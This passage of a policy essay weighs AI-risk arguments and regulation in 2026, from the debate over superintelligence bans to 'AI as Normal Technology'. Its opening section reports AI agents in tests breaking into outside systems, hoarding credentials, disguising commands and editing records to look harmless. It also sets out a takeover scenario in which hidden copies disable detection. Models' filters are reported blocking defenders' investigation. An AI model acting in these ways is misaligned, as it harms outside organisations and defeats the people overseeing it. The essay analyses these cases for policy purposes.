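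Anthropic has reported four similar cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. MeriTalk describes one at Meta.

### What the incidents show about the argument

They strongly support the premise that AI can act. These agents were less capable than December's best models, but they still broke into an AI company.

They also support the premise about intentions, since nobody at OpenAI wanted any of this. OpenAI found that the research model's attempts to find hidden files and test the system's limits became more common during one of its training runs, and that training then reinforced them. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

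Bostrom's second claim gets mixed support. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group later, which is close to what he predicted about resources. But the agents showed no general urge to survive. Several volunteered for risky experiments and ended their own runs early so that the others could learn something. In Bostrom's account, staying in operation is only a means to an agent's goals, so an agent that expects others to pursue those goals loses little by stopping.

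The security writer Bruce Schneier prefers a simpler explanation. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he calls it "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want. On this view, the agents pursued their assigned task by any route they could find and had no ambitions of their own. The British test fits this quite well. The institute had not thought it necessary to tell the agents to leave real people alone, and a mistake in the set-up made some tasks look impossible by honest means.

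The explanation fits the OpenAI breach less well. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. In the British case too, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly. When somebody publicly challenged Mythos 5's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. Even an AI that did exactly what it was told would be dangerous if nobody could word its instructions safely.

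Cotra finds the breach much more alarming. She writes that it feels more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. In her scenario, agents keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company and disable the systems that might detect it. The group grows as the company hands over more of its work, until governments and armies depend on it as well. At the end of August she thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

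Cotra's percentage is an impression, and the remaining half looks harder. The agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. As Cotra says, they were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. But some of the methods they tried would have misled people too. In about 7% of the transcripts her team examined, an agent disguised which command it was running.

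People were able to stop the system in every incident. Hugging Face removed the intruders before it knew whose they were. OpenAI ended the test runs and locked away the model's weights. The British institute shut down every run within an hour of its first alert. People were much worse at noticing what the systems were doing. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw that an agent had forbidden internet access, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not realise what the agents were doing. Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for nearly two months.

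It is uncertain how completely the agents were stopped. Cotra's team studied events only up to 13 July, and the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research network after that. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cited in Platformer, says the public evidence doesn't rule out hidden copies left behind, though he doubts there were any. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read thousands of pages of transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

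No one knows how often such behaviour occurs outside tests. In the British exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. In its first search, Anthropic found three incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The two rates come from very different conditions, neither of which resembles ordinary use. Even at one in 47,000, a company that ran a million such jobs a day would have about 21 incidents daily.

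The incidents provide the least evidence about competition. The British institute admits that it kept giving agents open internet access for too long as they became more capable, and haste to beat a rival can't explain that, because the institute has no product to sell.

### Misuse needs no disobedient AI

The second argument applies even if every AI system does exactly what its user wants. Some people want to do great harm but lack the skill. A system with expert abilities could supply that skill, and if millions of people had access, a few of them would ask for that help.

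This argument has changed policy most in cybersecurity. Until 2026 Anthropic supported only modest laws, mainly on disclosure. Amodei explained in June that nobody had known what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have addressed the wrong ones. He changed his mind because, he wrote, Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the successor, Mythos 5, only by invitation, through a cyber defence programme called Project Glasswing.

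Amodei's word alone would be weak evidence, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. The summer's incidents are better evidence, because they involved several developers' models and real targets.

The main objection to restriction is that defenders need the same skills. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines instead. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, concluded that every defender everywhere should have broad access to AI.

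Supporters of restriction can answer that an attacker needs to find only one fault, so a defender has to repair them all. A head start for defenders is therefore worth having, and Project Glasswing is an attempt to give them one. But the project lets a private company decide who counts as a defender, and Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind on hacking suggests that the head start will last only about half a year.

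Biology worries many people more than hacking does, because a software company can release a fix in days while a new vaccine takes months at best. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology. The evidence is thinner than for hacking, and he wrote in June only that biological risks "may soon follow". Sanders and Casar point out that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, and infer that it could help with weapons that kill tens of millions. In the best-known published case, from 2025, trained scientists used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, not people. This shows that AI can help experts with design, but not that it can guide a beginner through the laboratory work, where people still fail for reasons that no instructions mention. Trials that compare beginners with and without AI on harmless laboratory tasks would be more informative than designs or a model's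 answers to test questions.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the files once they are released. Willison (2026) notes that Amodei warned in the summer that such models could be used for cyber and biological attacks, but also said Anthropic had never called for a ban on them.

A fix for one of these two problems can leave the other in place or make it worse. Perfect obedience would solve the loss-of-control problem but make AI more useful to a terrorist. Keeping a model inside the company that built it prevents most misuse, but the model could still escape from there, as the OpenAI agents did.

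### Responses, from the mildest to the strictest

**Voluntary principles.** THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft that Microsoft published in September for its own models. The draft requires them to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That is the right instruction for agents like OpenAI's, which kept going when a task looked impossible. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a written rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it.

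In a speech on 30 November, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree on shared principles of human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it as chair of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact has no text or signatories yet, and Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait until countries agree on principles.

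**Disclosure.** California already requires developers to report serious incidents. Such laws don't limit what developers can build, but they let everyone else learn what went wrong. The Medicare case shows why they might help. OpenAI told Australia about the breach at least 29 days after recording it, by emailing a general address for security tips. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls both the delay and the method inadequate. It recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines, and the government now plans a regulator with power to impose large penalties.

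A reporting duty doesn't help when nobody notices the incident. Its effect also depends on what companies have promised and how a regulator interprets those promises. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denies this and blames ambiguous wording in its own safety framework. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to look for the causes of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI allowed such an investigation over six days in July and August, but no law required it to.

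Amodei's June proposal for compulsory testing is the most detailed. He wants outside tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, and there would be protection against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for government-licensed private firms.

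Power over releases suits the misuse argument well, because a model that nobody outside the company can use is hard to misuse. It suits the loss-of-control argument less well, because it would not have prevented any of the three incidents. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare agent was also internal, and the British incident happened during the kind of outside test that Amodei wants to make compulsory. A law could address this by setting rules for internal use, as the Sanders–Casar bill does by counting internal use as deployment. A government also can't reverse the release of open weights, so those models have to be tested before release.

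One proposal is to pause AI development to gain time to solve the problem of intentions before AI becomes more capable. In March 2023 more than a thousand business leaders and researchers asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. Sanders' March 2026 bill would have caused a pause indirectly, by stopping work on new AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and electricity prices.

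The companies' own staff now ask for something milder. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes their July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the American government to help build the means to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. Amodei, Shane Legg and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

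Some investors call this regulatory capture, meaning that the leading companies want rules to protect them from smaller competitors. That is a reasonable suspicion about the companies, but it doesn't explain why so many of their researchers would ask for limits on their own work. A more serious problem is that a pause on new training would leave the existing models that misbehaved in use.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably, so it is in effect a pause with conditions and no end date. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed the statement with hundreds of other public figures. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban development permanently, punish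 violations with prison sentences, and commit the United States to seeking the same ban everywhere.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also signed. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues for a ban by comparison with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists had feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. Nobody has a similar calculation for superintelligence. The comparison is fair as a demand for evidence before anyone proceeds, but it is hard to apply. Physicists knew the equations for a burning atmosphere, while nobody knows what an equivalent proof about AI would look like, so a ban that waits for one could last for ever.

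### The case against a ban

Gary Marcus distrusts AI companies as much as many campaigners do. He signed the 2023 letter, and that May he told a Senate committee that he wanted an agency to review AI before its release, much as regulators review drugs. But he has since argued that AGI is not imminent. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would target a machine nobody is close to building, while unreliable systems already in use do harm now.

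Supporters of a ban reply that forbidding superintelligence would sacrifice almost nothing if it is far away, while waiting for proof could be fatal if it is near. This is a good argument for the Statement on Superintelligence, which forbids only superintelligence itself, but not for the Sanders–Casar bill, whose list of forbidden traits would affect research and products immediately.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects to restricting a technology itself. In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023), he argued that governments should regulate results rather than methods, write rules for particular industries rather than for AI in general, and let AI do whatever a person may legally do. By those principles, the law should punish a break-in whether a person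 or an AI commits it, and leave research alone. A ban would also give up medicines and other benefits that nobody can list in advance.

Existing law may not cover as much as this argument assumes. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken Australian law, he did not answer directly. His government's review suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which would fit Castro's principles quite well because it punishes a result. Supporters of a ban reply that such a law works only if people survive to bring the case, so punishment after the event makes sense for a breached statistics website but not for extinction. The strength of that reply depends on how likely extinction is, which brings the two sides back to the four premises.

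Enforcement is the other difficulty, because a ban in one country could let another take the lead. Browne answers that no government gains from a technology that nobody can control, so all of them should be willing to agree to a ban. That is true of governments that share his view of the danger. But a government that believed it could keep control would have good reason to sign and continue developing the technology in secret, and it could gain more if the others kept their word.

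## Whether policy should rest on the idea at all

Several kinds of critics reject the assumption that policy should prepare for the arrival of powerful AI. People who want to build it quickly and people who want to ban it share that assumption. The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet, as "normal", because people and institutions decided over decades how to use them.

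### Why a better model doesn't quickly change the world

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces better methods, such as a new kind of model. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products through firms, governments and households. Different factors limit the speed of each process, so faster invention may do little to speed up diffusion.

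Their main example is the electric factory. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station opened, once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines and retrained their workers.

Safety concerns also slow diffusion. Epic, an American hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing its predictions could partly reflect the doctor's diagnosis. Hospitals that have seen such failures have good reason to adopt new tools slowly.

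The essay also shifts attention from intelligence to power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. They say the feared loss of control would happen in two steps: more capable AI gains more power, and people then can't control it. Many safety researchers work on the second step by trying to give powerful systems the right goals, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first. For example, a payroll agent could prepare every payment in a company and still have no authority to send one. Engineers already limit access, monitor systems, install automatic cut-outs and make actions reversible, and they can do all of this without settling how intelligent the system is.

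"AI as Normal Technology" favours *resilience* over *nonproliferation*. Nonproliferation limits who can get powerful AI, through export controls, licences or bans on open weights. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether a shop or a fraudster sends it, so spam filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people better than a model that refuses. Nonproliferation also leaves a few companies in control of powerful AI, and a leak of one model's weights could defeat it.

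Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the two approaches can conflict. Open models help defenders and increase competition if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligent system impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore start with measures that help in either case, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and promote open models "cautiously", ready to change course.

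### How the argument fared in 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their view concerns AI's effects rather than its abilities. The year's famous proofs are therefore not evidence against it. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He also argued that people tend to treat self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence as one thing, when none of them implies any of the others.

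His team's measurements give one reason for slow diffusion. Over about two years of model releases, agents' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A firm can use an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks by giving it only those, but if the agent fails unpredictably 30% of the time, somebody has to check all its work.

The economic half of the argument has held up fairly well, since productivity is still growing at about its usual rate. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told an audience of historians in November that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

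The safety half of the argument is weaker. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He accepted that its effects on jobs would be slow, but thought its dangers could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies sell. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They clarified that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

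Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful about defense because of what happened with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to find faults. Fuzzers have been far better than unaided people at finding faults for years. Anyone can download one, but they became mainly a tool for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they concede that American governments have done little to build resilience. A policy that needs many agencies to cooperate is also harder to carry out than an order to a handful of companies.

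They also call an intervention "extraordinary" if it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these conditions it meets, the stronger the justification has to be. Amodei's plan for compulsory testing would go through Congress, so it meets at most the first two. An emergency order against a single model could meet all three.

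The incidents of summer 2026 are harder to fit with their view. They wrote in their guide that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had deployed the main model responsible. The original essay predicted that a system that pursued its instructions too literally would fail in low-stakes settings, and that its owners would shut it down and redesign it. These agents did fail in a test, but they did damage during it. In the essay's favour, the problems were largely with isolation and monitoring, which are ordinary engineering, and Hugging Face removed the intruders with its own defences.

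*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is correct, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede it by declining to forecast beyond the stage they describe.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have since begun studying self-improvement themselves. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a nonprofit called STABL, which will measure progress towards it. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote on open-ended research problems. The three also observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics believe that capability alone will decide what happens to society. The executives want to speed up its growth and the critics want to slow it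 down, and both neglect the institutions between capability and its effects on society.

### What they agree on with the authors of *AI 2027*

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in late 2025, lists 11 points on which Narayanan and Kapoor agree with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. Several of the points depend on defining "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. Both groups accept that AI is a normal technology before that point, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think a system would have to learn from slow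 contact with the real world.

The statement includes some expectations that readers can already check:

- AI might match expert people on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra has since done so on that test, though only with the adapted setup.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still fail to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website. This is still open.
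- In early 2029, people would still do most jobs, and AI would probably be unable to discover new science independently. The second half already looks wrong if mathematics counts as science, given the invariant subspace result.

The forecast is also no longer shared. The three *AI 2027* authors then gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035, and their group has since moved its forecasts much earlier.

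Their agreement on policy has lasted better because it does not depend on a date. Both groups want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to employ people who understand the technology. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. They also want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", which requires officials to have some concept of what that would be. So even these critics still use the idea, but as a hazard to watch for rather than as the basis for all other policy.

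### Does the idea distract from present harms and from power?

*Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the New York research group AI Now Institute, argues that AGI is a myth companies use to shut down debate, and that the real issue is who holds power over whom. If people believe AI will soon cure cancer, companies can make complaints about its electricity use or its effect on wages look petty. Talk of extinction can have the same effect, since almost any other harm is small by comparison.

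Narayanan and Kapoor share much of this concern. Their essay lists discrimination, mass surveillance, job losses, inequality and concentrated power among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology. Past forecasts also give the objection some support. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide points out that by September 2025 AI had not swung elections in the way many people had predicted, but AI companions had harmed some users, which most observers had not expected.

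Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, raises the same objection against Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. Watters, who writes about technology in education, thinks the word "normal" also presents AI as the inevitable next step in progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers in post-war America shaped automation to suit the companies and military agencies that paid for it. On this view, the public should first decide whether it wants the technology. The criticism seems unfair because Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly rejects technological determinism, though the essay does spend more time on how to adapt to AI than on whether to refuse it.

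Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that researchers can aim either to replace workers or to make teams of people and models more effective. Anthropic's definition measures a system by what it does without people, so a government that adopted that definition as a target could subsidise replacing workers without having chosen to.

The best reply to AI Now is that powerful AI is no longer a remote possibility. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000. A government would be negligent if it ignored such systems because campaigners had other priorities.

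This answers the claim that the technology is imaginary, but not the worry that it concentrates power. A shorter proof has no bearing on who owns Claude, who sets its rules or who gets the profits. If anything, greater capability makes those questions more urgent. Concerns about dangerous models and concentrated power can also support the same law, since disclosure rules that help outsiders spot a dangerous model also help them hold its owner to account. The two concerns conflict over measures such as licensing, which might keep dangerous models from spreading but would leave fewer companies in control. The objection about power is therefore a good reason to examine how each policy affects concentration, but not to stop thinking about powerful AI.

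### Does it serve the companies that promote it?

A company that warns its product could overturn the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Musser observes that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) sets the latest claims about self-improving AI beside Anthropic's plan to sell shares that same week at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and points to the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

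Defenders of the companies answer that this would be a strange way to advertise, because warnings invite regulation, which can cost a company a great deal. Along with Amodei's June essay, Anthropic released draft legislation that would let the government block its models, and promised substantial money to support it. Companies also can't control how others use their warnings. Sanders' data centre bill, for example, quotes Hassabis and Amodei, though neither man's company had asked for the bill.

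That reply refutes the claim that the warnings are only marketing, but not the subtler claim that the companies expect regulation anyway and prefer a kind they can afford. Suppose that compulsory testing costs $20 million a model. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. A large company can therefore dislike a rule and still benefit from it, because the rule hurts its smaller rivals more.

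Neither version shows that the idea is false. Tobacco companies had a financial interest in denying that smoking caused cancer, but the medical evidence, not that interest, showed they were wrong. Self-interest should change how much weight a claim gets before anyone else has checked it. Anyone with a computer and enough time can run the Riemann proof through a proof checker, so Anthropic's motives hardly matter there. They matter more for its staff's estimates of their own productivity, and a law that relied on those estimates should require the company to show its data to an independent body.

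### Is it too vague to be proved wrong?

Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. If people can count every success as AGI's arrival and every failure as a sign that it is still to come, no evidence could settle whether it has arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They don't think AI could, in any useful sense, be more intelligent than people who are using AI.

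A more precise definition can measure the wrong thing. Their essay describes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040. The definition was clear, but a system could pass the exams without being able to do anybody's job. LawAI, a legal research group, instead defines transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition captures what matters, but governments could apply it with confidence only after the transition had begun.

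The reply is that better definitions exist. Shane Legg's test for minimal AGI and the AI Futures Project's standard for a superhuman researcher both describe results that a system could clearly fail to reach. Anthropic's four properties are vaguer, but definite enough for evidence to show that a system lacks one. Current systems have the weak form of physical control, for instance, but don't work alone for weeks as a good employee would.

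This answers the objection to the idea itself, but not to the way people often use it. A forecast that powerful AI "could" arrive by 2027 remains true whatever happens, unless the forecaster attaches a probability. If Anthropic had given a 70% chance that an AI system would pass a named test by the end of 2027, a failure to do so would count against its judgement. Legislators could ask for forecasts in that form before acting on them.

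The alternative is also open to the charge of vagueness. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as "almost tautological" to people who share their view, and a theory is hard to test if no breakthrough should count against it. However, they have made two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the whole framework.

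### Regulating specific abilities instead

A legislator could avoid much of this dispute by regulating specific dangerous abilities. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that everyone knows AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, and that the useful question is where the risk lies. A rule should then target that point. Amodei's testing plan, which names four dangers, partly follows this approach.

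| Ability | What testers could measure | Protection outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Whether the model can break into a copy of a real network | Faster repairs, rewards for reporting faults |
| Help with biological weapons | Whether beginners do better with it on harmless laboratory tasks | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, control of dangerous materials |
| Automated AI research | How much of a research project it completes without people | Very little, as the work happens inside AI companies |

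A rule based on specific abilities, such as hacking, is much clearer because nobody has to decide which humans a model must match or what share of "most domains" it has mastered. A developer can run the test before release, and a court can look at the result. The rule can also change with the danger. If every company that makes DNA screened its orders properly, a government could safely relax its limits on models that know a lot about viruses. Drafting is still difficult, as the broad list of precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill shows, but testers and lawyers can improve a definition of hacking more easily than a definition of superintelligence.

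A list covers only the dangers that its authors thought of. A hacking test on a single agent, for example, could have missed the teamwork among OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face breach. A list can also miss dangers that come from combining abilities. A model might fall just short of the limits for hacking, persuasion and earning money, and still be able to pay and persuade an employee to complete a break-in that it couldn't manage alone.

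Some dangers, such as a model hiding its mistakes or ignoring a prohibition, depend on how the model tends to behave rather than on what it can do. Amodei adds loss of control to his list to cover these, but that heading is much broader than the others and brings back some of the vagueness the list was supposed to remove. No list of abilities would address concentrated power or a slow loss of jobs to systems that work as intended.

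Hacking and biological weapons are dangerous in themselves, so a legislator can restrict them without any theory of where AI is heading. Automated AI research is harder to restrict on these grounds, because a program that designs better training methods harms nobody directly. The main reason to restrict it is that it might produce either more dangerous versions of the other abilities or systems that people can't control. It also has hardly any of the outside protections that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. A government can therefore write a rule about automated research without using the word "superintelligence", but it will struggle to explain why the rule is needed without some version of the idea.

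### Britain acts without a definition

The British government has tried to take the idea seriously without deciding what it means. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer of 3 December 2025 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, and that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". He said the AI Security Institute would gather evidence on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and the government would take further steps "where required".

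In the House of Lords in January 2026, a minister again said that people were still debating what superintelligence is and whether anyone could achieve it. According to the record on Westminster Brief, the government thought existing regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use. For example, a medical regulator would check an AI product for hospitals. The institute would study the most advanced models and pass on what it found.

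LawAI makes a good argument for this approach. It reasons that if transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, but nobody knows what it will be able to do, governments should concentrate on keeping their options open. Expertise and early warning are useful whether or not AI turns out to be normal. The British institute has produced evidence that governments would otherwise lack, including its frank report on the agents that attacked real targets during its own test.

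The weakness is that a government can keep gathering evidence indefinitely. A Liberal Democrat peer complained that the governing party had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models and, 18 months later, had not even published a consultation. Another peer proposed a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, like the one Mary Warnock led on human embryology from 1982, before many of the techniques existed. The minister pointed to the institute's work instead.

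Britain still had no bill when the prime minister gave the warning in November 2026. Even without defining superintelligence, ministers could name the test results or incidents that would make them legislate, such as a model that completes a substantial AI research project alone or one that evades its developer's monitoring for a week. Without such a commitment, "where required" leaves the decision to whoever is in office when the evidence arrives.
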